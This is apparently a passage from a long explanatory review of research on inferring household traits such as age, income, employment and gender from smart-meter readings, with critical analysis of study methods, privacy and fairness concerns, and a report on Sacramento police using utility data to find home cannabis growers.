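average per-class accuracy = (recall for young + recall for middle + recall for old) / 3

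A program that always answers "middle" scores (0 + 1 + 0) / 3, or 0.33. A random forest scored 0.40 and the new network 0.53. The network recognised more of the young and old households than the random forest did, but got more of the middle-aged ones wrong. The gap between their scores is too large to be explained by which homes happened to be in the test set. However, most of the older neural networks also beat the random forest on this measure, so the new network's advance over them was probably smaller than that gap. Luo and colleagues conclude that inferring such attributes from meter data alone "remains a formidable challenge".

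### Pretrained models

Unlabelled readings are plentiful, but labels are scarce because each one requires a survey answer. Pretraining lets a network learn from the unlabelled readings first. In *Self-supervised CNN for user behavior analysis on smart meter data*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025) made two distorted copies of each week in the Irish data, for example by adding noise or hiding some of the readings. They trained a network to produce similar internal descriptions for copies of the same week and different ones for copies of different weeks. They then trained it on the labels.

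The network was 75.8% accurate in inferring the age of the main earner, 78.0% for whether that person had retired and 65.8% for whether the household had children. Always choosing the most common answer would be right 67%, 70% and 71% of the time, so the network was less accurate on children than a program that always answers "no". It was three to four percentage points more accurate than the best network without pretraining, and 0.3 to 1.7 points more accurate than the best other pretrained model.

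That network was trained only on Irish load profiles. Developers train a foundation model on broad data, and others adapt it to many tasks. Research on such models for energy data has focused on tasks other than inferring attributes. *FETS Benchmark* (2026) tests them on forecasting, and *Bridging Smart Meter Gaps* (2025) tests them on filling in missing readings. *WattCouncil* (2026) uses language models for the reverse task, producing a load profile from a description of a household.

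Adapting a foundation model to the inference task looks feasible, since a utility could use the model's internal description of each load profile as input to a small classifier trained on a few hundred surveyed homes. Most of the time-series models reviewed in *Can Time-Series Foundation Models Perform Building Energy Management Tasks?* (2025) could not take in accompanying data such as the outdoor temperature, which helps to reveal electric heating. Newer models may remove that obstacle, but no model can distinguish two households whose readings are alike.

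### Which attributes are easy, and why

The doctoral thesis *Predictive Analytics for Energy Efficiency and Energy Retailing* (Hopf, 2019) extended the Swiss analysis to 19 attributes and added information about each home's building and surroundings from OpenStreetMap, a public online map. The table gives the average MCC for predictions from a single week of data.

| Attribute | Meter and weather data (Hopf and colleagues) | Map data added (Hopf) |
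|---|---|---|
| House or apartment | not tested | 0.66 |
| Age of the building | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Type of water heating | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Heat pump | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Occupant lives alone | not tested | 0.33 |
| Type of space heating | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Living area | not tested | 0.25 |
| Number of residents | not tested | 0.22 |
| Number of appliances | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Children | not tested | 0.08 |
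| Age of the appliances | −0.02 | 0.07 |
| Solar installation | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Satisfaction with the utility | not tested | 0.00 |

Electric heating is fairly easy to detect because it uses a lot of electricity and space heating runs more in cold weather. Hopf and colleagues detected heat pumps and electric space heating better between November and April, while they could predict the type of water heating equally well all year.

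Household size is also one of the easier attributes to infer, because more people usually means more washing, cooking and lighting. But two people who bake often and tumble-dry all their laundry can use more energy than a frugal family of four. Programs are better at recognising someone who lives alone than at giving the exact number of residents. On the scale that Radovanovic and colleagues use, even these easier attributes mostly have a weak relationship with the meter readings.

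The result for houses and apartments is the best in the table, but it does not come from meter data alone. The map shows the ground area of the building, which helps to distinguish a family house from a block of flats. The map probably also explains most of the improvement for the age of the building, since neighbouring houses often date from the same period. On the Irish data, without a map, Gajowniczek and colleagues reached an AUC of at most 0.65 for house type. Their task was harder, though, because nearly all the Irish homes were houses and the program had to infer whether they were detached. A company that holds customers' addresses can add the map data for free, so the higher figure may be more relevant to privacy.

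The hard attributes are difficult to infer for different reasons. Whether customers like their utility has no obvious effect on when they use electricity. An old fridge uses more electricity than a new one of the same size, but a second fridge would also raise a home's consumption. Children are difficult to distinguish from additional adults. Age affects the readings mainly through people's daily schedules, and a 60-year-old who retired early can have the same schedule as a 70-year-old. Only 29 of the Swiss homes had solar installations, so each test included just a handful, and a few different answers could change the score considerably.

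To describe a household, a program has to get several attributes right at once. If it predicts each of three attributes correctly for 80% of homes and its errors are independent, it gets all three right for only 51%. Hopf found that a classifier did better when it learned a combination of attributes as a single category. For dwelling type and number of residents, this gave an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.34 from combining separate predictions afterwards.

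### Would it work on other homes?

A fair test uses homes that were not in the training data. Hopf and colleagues divided the households into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Wang, Pan and colleagues instead treated each week as a separate example. They had about 310,000 weeks from 4,232 homes, used 80% for training and the rest for testing, and do not report keeping each home's weeks in the same set. If they divided the weeks at random, a typical home had nearly 60 weeks in the training set and about 15 in the test set. The network could then learn to recognise a particular home by its habits and repeat the label it had learned for it, which would not work for a home that had never answered the survey.

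Wang, Pan and colleagues achieved 75% recall for age, far above the average of 53% that Luo and colleagues obtained from the same trial. Overlap between the two sets could explain the gap. But the figures may not be comparable, because Wang, Pan and colleagues do not explain how they averaged recall over the three age categories. Their network also reached only 66% on children, and it should have done better if it had memorised the homes.

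Small samples also make accuracy estimates less reliable. Hopf found that accuracy on the Swiss data could vary by 5% to 10% depending only on how the program happened to divide the homes. Many reported improvements between methods are smaller than that, although results from the much larger Irish sample should vary less.

CLASS, the three neural networks described above and *Rethinking the privacy of the smart grid*, which infers household size and the presence of children, all rely on data from the same homes in the Irish trial, collected in 2009 and 2010. After a decade of competition on this one dataset, some of the progress may come from methods that suit its peculiarities. The data are also old. Luo and colleagues predicted the proportion of energy-efficient light bulbs in each home, which was half or less in 65% of the homes. LED lamps, electric cars and working from home have changed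 load profiles since then. Newer datasets exist, such as the year of readings from more than 1,000 homes in the Salzburg study *Predicting Socio-Demographic Characteristics from Load Profiles*.

Hopf tested whether classifiers for four attributes work in a country other than the one they were trained in. Classifiers trained on Irish homes lost 2.7% of their accuracy on average when used on Swiss homes, and those trained on Swiss homes lost 3.4% when used on Irish homes. The largest loss was in recognising people who live alone, where the classifier trained on Swiss homes was right for 81% of Irish homes, compared with 87% for the one trained on Irish homes.

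Accuracy is also a poor measure of how well a classifier transfers between countries, so these small losses are weak evidence that it transfers well. For children, the Irish classifier was right for 71% of Irish homes and the Swiss one for 68%, but about 71% of homes in the trial had no children, so always guessing "no children" would have been about as accurate. The problem is clearer in a second test, which used annual consumption and map data. A classifier trained in Switzerland was 98% accurate on the heating type of German homes, but 98% of those homes had no electric heating, and even a classifier trained in Germany could not predict the heating type better than chance. For water heating in Swiss homes, accuracy dropped from 64% to 50% when the training data came from Germany. A classifier may well work in another country, but these tests do not establish how much of its predictive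 skill it keeps there.

Even within one town, the homes that supply the labels may differ from the rest. Only 6% of the Swiss utility's customers answered the online survey, and people who volunteer for a survey about energy may be more likely than their neighbours to own a heat pump or be at home. Hopf and colleagues considered a representative sample unnecessary for their analysis, which is reasonable if the aim is to test whether the readings contain any information about an attribute. To learn how often the predictions are right for the other 94%, the utility would have to pick some of those customers at random and persuade them to answer.

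## Can income and wealth be inferred?

Income is the money a household receives over a year, and wealth is what it owns minus what it owes. A retired couple who own a large house outright can have a modest income and considerable wealth. Social class, in most official statistics, depends on the main earner's occupation, and employment status records only whether somebody has a job. Researchers sometimes group all four under "socio-economic status", but most of the studies below predicted either income or employment. None of the studies had data on savings, debts or property values, so they did not test whether a program can infer wealth.

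The income labels differ too. In the Irish trial, the person who answered the questionnaire reported their own net income, so a household could count as poor because a lower earner had filled in the form. The American studies used household income, split at $100,000 or $150,000 a year.

Beckel and colleagues included attributes related to socio-economic status in their tests of CLASS. They reported accuracy of over 70% for many attributes, but the attributes tested also included characteristics of the building and appliances, so this figure doesn't show how accurately CLASS can infer income in particular.

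A program can look for signs of income in how much electricity a home uses and when, and in what the readings reveal about the occupants' possessions.

### How much electricity a household uses

Richer households tend to use more electricity because they have larger homes and more appliances. Economists measure this link by the income elasticity, the percentage by which energy use rises when income rises by 1%. Suppose that the elasticity is 0.2. A household with twice the income of another then uses 2^0.2 = 1.15 times as much energy, or 15% more. To infer income, a program has to reverse the calculation:

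income ratio = (use ratio)^(1/0.2) = (use ratio)^5

This magnifies every error. If a second fridge raises a home's consumption by 10%, the program's estimate of the household's income rises by 61%. The elasticity also varies between homes. *How much extra energy does a household use when its income rises?* (2017), from the Irish research institute ESRI, reports that it depends on how much energy the household already uses.

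Anderson, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Electricity consumption and household characteristics*, compared income with other influences on consumption. They used readings from 3,488 homes in the Irish trial, taken on Tuesdays to Thursdays over four weeks in autumn 2009. They then fitted a regression, which estimates the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant.

| Difference between two homes | Extra electricity per day |
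|---|---|
| Three or more residents instead of one or two | 11.6 kWh |
| Children in the home | 5.5 kWh |
| Main respondent not in paid work | 5.0 kWh |
| Income one band higher, out of six | 3.2 kWh |

Income affects consumption, but family size can easily mask the effect. By these estimates, a family of four with children, no paid work and an income in the lowest band would use about 6 kWh a day more than a working couple in the highest band, so a program that ranked homes by consumption would place the poorer household above the richer one.

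The four characteristics together explained only 20% of the variation in daily use. Another 61% came from other lasting differences between homes. Some of these probably come from the building, since the same people would use very different amounts of energy in different buildings, as Huebner, Hamilton and colleagues note. A poorly insulated home with electric heating can have a high bill because its occupants cannot afford to improve it.

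Electric water heating has a similar effect. At least 19% of the Irish homes heated water with an electric immersion heater. A three-kilowatt heater running for two hours a day adds 6 kWh to daily use, about as much as a rise of two income bands. Anderson and colleagues accept this as a source of error, because a statistics office would not know which homes have such heaters.

Illness can also make a poor household look rich. Someone who is ill may be home all day and need more heating, and some medical equipment runs continuously. A 300-watt oxygen concentrator uses 7.2 kWh in 24 hours, more than the difference in daily electricity use between two income bands.

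Solar panels can have the opposite effect. A home that uses 14 kWh a day but generates 9 kWh of it on its own roof draws only 5 kWh from the grid, so it may look like the home of one frugal person. This was hardly a problem in the Irish trial, where only 1% of households reported heating with renewable energy and 2% used it for hot water. It matters more in recent data. Tekler (2024), in *Clustering Household Electricity and Gas Load Profiles in the UK*, had to allow for negative electricity readings because some of the homes had panels. But exports to the grid also make panels easy to detect, so a program that checks for exports can avoid mistaking a home with panels for a frugal one. Pinto and Gorman (2025), in *Using smart meters to identify energy use profiles*, an analysis for the British innovation charity Nesta, assume that a home has panels if it exported any electricity during the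 year and no other record shows whether it does.

Tekler's results also suggest that income has a fairly weak link with consumption. A clustering program divided 139 British homes into 123 with ordinary electricity use and 16 with much higher use. Tekler then trained a second program to predict each home's group from the occupants' survey answers. The most useful answers were the household's energy bill and the number of rooms, while income was less useful. The bill's importance is unsurprising because it is largely another measure of consumption. The number of rooms is more informative, but it doesn't reliably identify heavy users. Half of the 16 heavy users had six or more rooms, compared with 22% of the others, so about 27 of the 35 large homes were in the ordinary group.

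### The timing of use and employment

People with jobs outside the home use less electricity at home during working hours, so the timing of use should help a program infer employment. Anderson and colleagues used two measures of timing. The evening consumption factor is average use between 4 p.m. and 8 p.m. divided by average use during the rest of the day. The load factor is a day's average use divided by its maximum, so it is high when consumption is steady.

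Among the Irish households, the homes of people without paid work had a lower evening factor and a higher load factor, as expected if they were at home during the day. Income had no statistically significant effect on either measure, but it was related to the amount of electricity used, including between 2 a.m. and 5 a.m., when most of the load comes from appliances that are always on. The effect of employment on timing was also small, as income, employment, household size and children together explained about 1% of the variation in each of the two timing measures.

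Anderson and colleagues then reversed the analysis and predicted whether the main respondent had paid work. With only the two timing measures, the program was right for 59.3% of 3,160 households. Just over 59% of the respondents were in work, so always guessing "employed" would have done about as well. Accuracy rose to 63.9% when the researchers added groups of homes with similar load profiles and a measure of how closely each day resembled the next. It reached 70.1% when they also added the household's size and whether it included children, which they assumed a statistics office would know from other records. They tested the program on the same homes they had fitted it to, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

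Homes with one resident should be easier, because nobody else's routine affects the readings. Curbelo Montañez and Hurst (2020), in *A Machine Learning Approach for Detecting Unemployment Using the Smart Metering Infrastructure*, selected 799 people in the Irish trial who lived alone. They computed 15 features from each person's readings for 2010 and added the person's sex. Of the six classifiers they compared, a small neural network did best. It recognised 54% of the employed people and 83% of the others. They kept a fifth of the homes for testing, about 160, so these rates correspond to roughly the following counts:

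| | Program answers "employed" | Program answers "not employed" |
|---|---|---|
| Employed (59) | 32 | 27 |
| Not employed (100) | 17 | 83 |

The accuracy is therefore about 72%, compared with 63% for a program that always answers "not employed". The MCC is about 0.39, at the top of the range that Radovanovic and colleagues call weak. The network's AUC was 0.74, with a plausible range of 0.66 to 0.82 because there were so few test homes.

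Curbelo Montañez and Hurst put retired people in the "unemployed" category, together with people who were looking for work and people who were not. Despite the paper's title, the study therefore did not test whether a program can detect unemployment. In the trial as a whole, almost 30% of main respondents were retired and only 11% were out of work for other reasons, including study and caring duties, so most of the people labelled "unemployed" were probably retired. If a government used the program to offer help with finding a job, as the paper proposes, many of the offers would go to retired people. Curbelo Montañez and Hurst plan to separate the retired from the unemployed in future work. They do not report how the classifiers perform without the person's sex as an input, so it is unclear how much the meter data contributes.

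*Characterizing Residential Load Patterns by Household Demographic and Socioeconomic Factors* (Wei and Wang, 2021) also examines timing, but it predicts electricity use from household traits rather than traits from electricity use. Wei and Wang sorted the daily load profiles of 312 American homes into seven shapes, such as a morning peak or a late-night peak. They then trained a neural network to predict how often each home would have each shape from the residents' ages, income and education and the home's floor area. The network fitted the data much better than simpler formulas did, but this does not mean that a program could work out income from the shapes. Many different households can share one shape, and Wei and Wang did not isolate the effect of income. They explain the differences between their three example homes by the presence of people over 65 and young children.

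### Estimates for a census

Anderson and colleagues hoped to produce statistics for neighbourhoods between censuses, not to profile individual households. The United Kingdom holds a census every ten years, and the first results appear about two years later. Income was of particular interest because the planners of the 2011 census had dropped a question about it, fearing that people would find it intrusive and not respond. An estimate from meter readings would fill that gap, but it would also give the state information that many people might have declined to provide.

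Averages over a neighbourhood can be useful even if many individual predictions are wrong, provided that the statisticians know the error rates. Suppose that the neural network of Curbelo Montañez and Hurst worked equally well everywhere. In an area where 80% of people are employed, it would label 47% "employed" (0.54 × 0.80 + 0.17 × 0.20). In an area where 40% are employed, it would label 32% that way. Both counts are too low, and the real gap of 40 percentage points has shrunk to 15. A statistician can correct for this:

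employed share = (labelled share − 0.17) / (0.54 − 0.17)

The correction also enlarges random errors. For the smallest British census areas, which typically contain about 125 households, the corrected estimate would have a typical error of about 11 percentage points. It would be much more precise for a city. However, error rates may differ between areas, for example where many people work from home or on night shifts, and including more homes does not remove this error. Anderson and colleagues could not compare their estimates with census results because the Irish data did not include the homes' locations.

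### Possessions as signs of wealth

A few expensive possessions use so much electricity that they should show up even in half-hourly data. A seven-kilowatt car charger adds 3.5 kWh to every half-hourly reading while it runs, about seven times the average reading in the Irish trial. A sauna heater of similar power would produce a peak lasting an hour or two, perhaps on the same evenings each week. A one-kilowatt pool pump that runs for eight hours a day would add 8 kWh to the daily total in summer and nothing in winter.

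But a cheaper appliance can produce a similar usage pattern. Pinto and Gorman list high overnight use as a possible sign of either electric car charging or storage heating, which warms bricks at night when electricity is cheap. Car charging may suggest a well-off household, while storage heating is common in homes without gas, including small rented flats. Even a correct detection is weak evidence of wealth, because the car may belong to an employer and a pool may have come with a rented house.

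Air conditioning can be detected in still coarser data, because homes that have it use more electricity on hot days. *Understanding electricity consumption behaviour through Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of Italian smart-meter data, estimates which customers have air conditioning from their daily totals. It does not test whether those customers are richer. The researchers had no household incomes, so they assigned each customer the income distribution of the surrounding municipality or postal area. Anyone with a customer's address can do the same without meter data. A supplier already has the address, so the useful test is whether adding the readings improves its guess about income.

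The highest accuracy for income comes from a study that used floor area as well as meter readings. *Household Income Estimation Method Based on Power Data and Machine Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Kwan, 2019, in Chinese) covers 371 American homes from the project based in Austin, Texas, divided into those with incomes below $100,000 and the rest. The researchers computed 13 features from a year of readings, such as the average, the maximum and the number of hours in which use exceeded certain levels. They then added floor area because it is easy to obtain and rarely changes. This raised the accuracy of the best classifier, a support vector machine, by 15 percentage points, and accuracy reached 81% when they kept only the seven most useful features.

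Without floor area, the same classifier was right only about two thirds of the time. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many homes were in each income group, so it is unclear how much better than guessing either result is. If 65% of the homes had been in the larger group, always guessing that group would have been almost as accurate as using the electricity features. Floor area was also the most important of the 14 features in their ranking, but they did not test it by itself. Floor area alone might have predicted income group nearly as well as floor area and meter data together.

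The 81% is also uncertain because the test set contained only about 74 homes, which gives a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The researchers describe adjusting the classifiers repeatedly to improve their accuracy and do not mention using separate data for this. If they used the test homes, the 81% is probably too high.

Batra and colleagues used data from the same Texan project to test whether disaggregation helps predict income. They reasoned that a powerful air conditioner might indicate a larger or richer household. They had a month of one-minute readings from 50 homes, 33 of which had incomes below $150,000, so always guessing "below" would be right 66% of the time. Adding features from separately metered heating and cooling, such as maximum power and average use at night, raised accuracy for income by four percentage points. The gain was two points when they instead used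 Hart's method to estimate heating and cooling from the home's total use.

In a sample of 50 homes, two percentage points is one home, so the gain may be due to chance. The experiment does show that disaggregation can capture some of the relevant features without being very accurate. Hart's method had a 55% error in estimating the energy used for heating and cooling, but its estimates of maximum power still had a correlation of 0.65 with the measured values.

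Both American studies also divided households at a high income. A program that separates households above and below $150,000 may be useful to a company that sells expensive heat pumps, but it does little to help find people who cannot pay their bills.

### Finding households in fuel poverty

A household is in fuel poverty if it cannot afford to keep its home adequately warm. Suppliers and councils would like to find such households so they can offer them insulation, a cheaper tariff or help with debts. Many people who would object to a supplier estimating their income for marketing might accept it for this purpose.

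Fuel poverty is hard to infer from meter data because it depends on the gap between the energy a household needs and the energy it can afford, and a meter records only the energy used. One fuel-poor family may heat a single room and use very little, while another in a draughty house with electric heaters may use a great deal and fall into debt. A program that looks for low consumption would miss the second family, and it would flag people who are on holiday, live in a well-insulated flat or like to save energy. In a home with gas heating, the electricity readings may look ordinary even when the heating is off all winter.

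Pinto and Gorman analysed half-hourly data from 5,994 British households from July 2023 to June 2024, including gas readings where homes had them. They used a clustering program to group homes with similar consumption. They expected some features, such as average daily use and day-to-day variation, to reflect whether a household could afford its energy. The clustering did not use income data. They added income brackets, tenure and other survey answers afterwards to describe the households in each group.

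This approach may show that low incomes are more common in one group than another, which could help a charity design its advice. It does not identify which members of a group are poor. The technical description also contains no test of how many fuel-poor homes the groups would capture or miss, and none of the other studies above measured this.

Suppose that 120 of 1,000 homes are in fuel poverty, and that a program detects them with the same error rates as the neural network that inferred employment. It would find 65 of them and miss 55. It would also flag 150 homes that are not in fuel poverty, so 30% of its flags would be correct. If a council only sends each flagged home an offer of free insulation advice, the 150 unnecessary letters do little harm. The 55 missed homes are a more serious problem if the council relies on the program and stops looking for people through doctors, benefit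 records or advice centres.

Gaps in the data could cause more homes to be missed. Pinto and Gorman began with 13,209 households and kept 45% of them, partly because they needed nearly complete readings. Even after they adjusted the sample for neighbourhood deprivation, the share from the most deprived fifth of areas fell from 20.8% to 19.6%, while the share from the least deprived fifth rose from 18.0% to 20.3%. These differences are small, and they did not test whether chance could explain them. But a program with the same requirements could not flag a cold home whose meter often loses its connection.

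## Can gender be inferred?

A smart meter records the electricity use of a whole home, so a load profile corresponds to one gender only when the occupant lives alone or everyone in the home has the same gender. For all other homes, researchers have to choose one resident, such as the main earner or the person who answered the survey, even though the meter does not separate that person's electricity use from anyone else's. Bell and Judson argue in *Household relations and domestic demand side response* that treating the household as a single consumer masks who lives there and how they use energy.

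### A label from a voice on the telephone

The Irish trial's survey data include a gender label, from an item called "Sex from voice?". Interviewers questioned participants by telephone, according to the dataset's catalogue entry, the Commission for Energy Regulation's *CER Smart Metering Project*. For this item they recorded the sex they guessed from the voice, so the label describes the apparent sex of whoever took the call.

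McCulloch (2012), in *Effects of Acoustic Perception of Gender on Nonsampling Errors in Telephone Surveys*, found that more than two thirds of survey firms rely at least partly on the interviewer's observation to record respondents' gender. McCulloch also compared interviewers' guesses with respondents' own answers in 25,138 American interviews by one polling institute, and 8.3% of the guesses were wrong. Interviewers recorded 12.6% of the women as men, but only 2.6% of the men as women. They had usually heard just a few words before guessing. In later surveys by the same institute and two other firms, interviewers heard the answer to one more question first, and the error rate was between 3% and 4.5%.

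The errors are far more common for transgender people. Riley, Blosnich and colleagues examined a 2014 American health survey in which 691 respondents identified as transgender, in *Vocal timbre and the classification of respondent sex in US phone-based surveys* (2017). In data from the same survey programme, interviewers recorded over 60% of transgender women as men and a similar share of transgender men as women, according to a summary from the University of Texas at Austin.

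For a classifier, misheard voices are a fairly small problem. Suppose that a program is right about 70% of people and that interviewers mislabel 8.3% of them at random. The measured accuracy is then

0.70 × 0.917 + 0.30 × 0.083 = 0.667

or about three percentage points too low. It matters much more who picked up the telephone. If either partner in a couple is equally likely to answer, chance decides whether their home counts as male or female, and two homes with identical load profiles can receive opposite labels. No program can be right about more than half of such homes on average. In the sample that the next study used, 22% of respondents lived alone. If all the others were couples of this kind, a program that recognised the sex of every person living alone would still reach an accuracy of only

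0.22 × 100% + 0.78 × 50% = 61%

The true limit is probably higher, because some shared homes contain only women or only men, and because the person who answers is not chosen at random. Someone who is home during the day is more likely to take a daytime call and also uses more electricity then. But a program that uses this connection has partly learned to identify who tends to be home when an interviewer calls.

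### A neural network trained on the label

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Socio-demographic Information Extraction from Load Profile Using Convolutional Neural Network*, used "Sex from voice?" as one of 13 labels. Their network took one week of half-hourly readings as input. Filters that detected patterns across neighbouring days as well as within a day were about 3% more accurate on average than filters that detected only patterns within a day. They sorted the homes by identification number, trained on the first 80% and tested on the rest, so the network could not score well by memorising homes.

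The number of homes is less certain. Wang and colleagues write that they used 782, with 76 weeks of data from each. Their table lists 24,928 weeks with the label "male" and 24,168 with the label "female", which comes to 328 men and 318 women, or 646 homes. (The table has other oddities. Its three age groups add up to only 322 homes, and just one of those has a main earner under 35.) With 646 homes, a program that always answered "male" would be right 51% of the time, and the test set would hold about 129 homes. The margin of error for a program that does no better than this is

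1.96 × √(0.51 × 0.49 / 129) = 0.086

so it could score anywhere from 42% to 59% through luck alone. This margin is somewhat pessimistic, because the network answers separately for each week and some of the luck averages out. Still, the 9,800 or so test weeks are far from being 9,800 independent tests, since every week from one home has the same label and most of them look alike.

Wang and colleagues give no separate figure for gender in their written results. They name three of the 13 attributes as exceeding 75% accuracy, and gender is not among them. Five others reached about 60% or less, which they call unsatisfactory. An accuracy of 60% would be hard to tell from chance, with an MCC of about 0.2, the bottom of the range that Radovanovic and colleagues call weak. An accuracy of 75% would correspond to an MCC of about 0.5, a moderate relationship.

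Wang and colleagues conclude that broadband, the type of cooker and double glazing are all very easy to identify, but these three successes are less impressive than they look. In their data, 88% of the homes with internet access had broadband, at least 85% of all homes had mostly double-glazed windows, and 71% cooked with electricity. A program could score well on these questions without using the readings, by always choosing the most common answer. That would not work for gender, where the two answers are almost equally common.

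The network could also score near 60% either by correctly inferring the gender of nearly everyone who lives alone and guessing for the other homes, or by doing slightly better than chance everywhere. The first would threaten the privacy of people living alone, but the second would hardly matter. The researchers would have to report the accuracy for one-person homes separately to tell the two apart.

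### How gender could affect the readings

Electricity use might reveal gender mainly because women and men spend their time differently. *Gender differences in time use across age groups* (García Román and Gracia, 2022) compared time diaries collected in ten countries between 2005 and 2015. Gender differences were smallest for sleep, meals and personal care, larger for leisure, and largest for housework, care and paid work. Housework often involves a stove or a washing machine, and a job outside the home reduces daytime electricity use. If women in a country do most of the weekday washing, a washing machine running at eleven on a Tuesday morning is weak evidence that a woman is at home.

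How weakly daily activities indicate gender depends on the country and on people's ages. García Román and Gracia found the widest gender gaps in time use in South Korea, Hungary and Italy, and the narrowest in Finland, Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom. A classifier trained on Italian homes might therefore do badly in Finland even if it worked well in Italy. The gaps in housework and care were wide between the ages of 30 and 44 and narrowed again after 65.

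This pattern makes gender harder to infer. People in their thirties and forties often live with a partner or children, so the meter combines the use of several people. If a husband took over the cooking from his wife and made dinner at the same hour, the readings would stay the same. People who live alone are often older, and many of the 799 in the employment study by Curbelo Montañez and Hurst were probably retired. The connection between gender and housework is therefore likely to be weakest in many of the homes where the readings can be matched to one person.

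Interviews with owners of solar panels illustrate why it is hard to infer gender from a couple's electricity use. In *Rebound and Spillovers*, 22 of the 28 households that did not sell all their solar power to the grid tried to use electricity while the sun was shining, mostly by running washing machines, driers and dishwashers. The women often did this work, while the men often presented themselves as the ones pushing for it. One man said that his wife did it because "the boss", meaning himself, required it. A load profile would show the midday wash, but not who had wanted the change or who had loaded the machine.

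There is also some evidence that differences in timing are small. Gram-Hanssen, Hanssen and colleagues (2025), in *The crisis that normalised time-shifting*, describe energy use for care as highly gendered, but they cite earlier research in which the peaks of different social groups came at about the same time and differed mainly in size.

A better test would compare people's diaries with their meter readings. Satre-Meloy, Diakonova and Grünewald (2019), in *Daily life and demand*, analysed such data from METER, a British project that was the first to collect activity records and electricity use in parallel on a large scale. They wanted to explain how consumption varies during the day, not to predict who was using the electricity.

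### Cleaner tests

The Irish data would allow a fairer test than the one by Wang and colleagues. One survey question identifies the people who live alone, according to *Daylight Saving Time*, a page of answers to users' questions from the data archive ISSDA. In these homes, the person interviewed by telephone was normally the only one using the electricity. Curbelo Montañez and Hurst had both the readings and the sex of their 799 people, but they used sex as an input for predicting employment. If a fifth of those homes were held back for testing, a program that predicted sex would need an accuracy about eight percentage points above chance before anyone could rule out luck.

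American survey data have not filled the gap. In *Towards Automated Occupant Profile Creation in Smart Buildings*, Anik, Gao and Meng used the 2015 Residential Energy Consumption Survey, in which 5,686 households answered questions about their homes, equipment and occupants. The survey includes the respondent's gender, but they trained programs to predict 16 other characteristics, including age, education and income. Gender remained among the 373 inputs, according to their account of which columns they removed. The inputs also included details that a meter does not record, such as kitchen appliances and the size of the home, so predicting gender successfully would have shown little about whether it can be inferred from load profiles.

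Single-sex student residences avoid the problem of mixed homes. *Dataset on the patterns of electricity consumption in public universities* reports that men's residences used more electricity than women's at two universities in south-western Nigeria, and less at a third. These figures are shares of total consumption, so they also depend on how many students lived in each building and do not establish how much a typical man or woman used. They do suggest that a rule such as "men use more" would not hold across campuses.

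### When a stereotype becomes a prediction

The ethical objection is that a program may do little more than apply a stereotype about who cooks or washes. Take an invented group of 100 women and 100 men who all live alone. Suppose that 60 of the women and 40 of the men cook most evenings, and that a program answers "woman" for everyone who does:

| | Cooks most evenings | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Women (100) | 60, labelled "woman" | 40, labelled "man" |
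| Men (100) | 40, labelled "woman" | 60, labelled "man" |

The accuracy is 60% and the MCC is 0.2. The people the program misclassifies are exactly those who don't fit the stereotype. A classifier with many features would not divide people so neatly, but it would still misclassify people more often if their routines were unusual for their gender. A program that can only output "male" or "female" misclassifies every non-binary person.

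In the example, more women than men do cook in the evening, so the program has learned a real difference between the groups. If a supplier only used the prediction to choose between two leaflets, the errors would do little damage. But the supplier's file would contain the word "woman", with no sign that it meant "cooks in the evening". If the supplier then sent cooking tips to "women" and offers of home automation to "men", it would be treating customers according to the stereotype, and sex is a characteristic that discrimination law protects. The supplier would also gain very little, since a customer's first name or title is usually a much better clue to gender than a load profile. The inference is more useful to someone who holds readings without names.

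Households often depart from the stereotype. Earlier researchers had found that husbands took an interest in electricity monitors and wives did not. Some couples interviewed for *20∶60∶20* fitted that description, but the researchers found that overall, interest in the monitors was evenly split between women and men. Of the 17 households that compared how much each person cared about electricity use, seven reported no difference, six said that the woman cared more and four said that the man did.

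A serious argument for considering gender is that ignoring it can hide unequal burdens. LSE's *Go ask Gladys why gender matters in energy consumption policy and research* criticises most research on energy use in rich countries for being blind to gender. Writing about Pakistan, Khalid says planners overlook women's energy needs partly for lack of separate data on them. Evening peak prices, for example, could create a burden that goes unnoticed. If a household uses 2 kWh a day for cooking and washing when electricity costs 20 pence more per kWh, it pays an extra 40 pence a day, or £146 a year. To avoid the charge, somebody has to cook earlier or do the laundry late at night. One person may end up doing this extra work even though the whole household saves money. Aggeli (2022), in *The gendering of energy household labour*, notes that women do more of these everyday tasks, while men do more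 to look after the home's digital technology.

In *Is Demand Side Response a Woman's Work?*, Johnson (2018) examined gender in an East London trial of smart meters and time-of-use tariffs. The trial covered 500 low-income homes, according to CREDS, a British centre for research on energy demand. Breukers used interviews and focus groups to study gender differences in two Dutch smart-grid pilots, and pointed out that some groups are less able than others to shift their electricity use.

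The argument is a good reason to collect data on gender, but not to infer it from the readings. In the invented group, 60% of the women and 40% of the men cook in the evening and would pay the peak price. An analyst who relied on the program's labels would find that 100% of the "women" and 0% of the "men" pay it, because the program labels everyone who cooks in the evening as a woman and everyone else as a man.

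## Has household energy data been used against residents?

Police in Sacramento, California, used household electricity data for about a decade to look for people illegally growing cannabis at home. The data came from the Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD), a publicly owned electricity supplier. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, represented residents who sued SMUD and the city. It reports that police had SMUD search the records of all 650,000 customers several times a year, and that SMUD gave police more than 33,000 tips about homes with high electricity use. In November 2025, a judge ruled that SMUD had broken a state confidentiality law.

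### How homes came under suspicion

California lets adults grow up to six cannabis plants at home. In 2017, Sacramento introduced a penalty of $500 for each plant above that limit, according to EFF's *First Amended Verified Petition for Writ of Mandate and Complaint*. A house with 200 plants over the limit could therefore bring a $100,000 penalty. EFF alleges that the city also fined landlords without evidence that they knew what their tenants were growing.

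A police captain and SMUD set up the program around 2014. The City of Sacramento's *Opposition to Petition for Writ of Mandate* (2025) describes how it worked from July 2023. About every three months, a civilian employee in the police cannabis unit sent SMUD a series of requests, each covering a whole zip code (a US postal area). SMUD replied with the name, address and monthly electricity use of every residential customer who had used at least 2,800 kWh in the previous month. The employee deleted the addresses outside the city and returned the list. SMUD then examined when the remaining homes used electricity, and kept on the list those with a 12-hour or 18-hour pattern.

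The pattern comes from the lamps, which indoor growers commonly run for 18 hours a day for young plants and 12 for mature ones. Eight one-kilowatt lamps running 12 hours a day use 2,880 kWh in a 30-day month, so a grow room of that size would meet both conditions.

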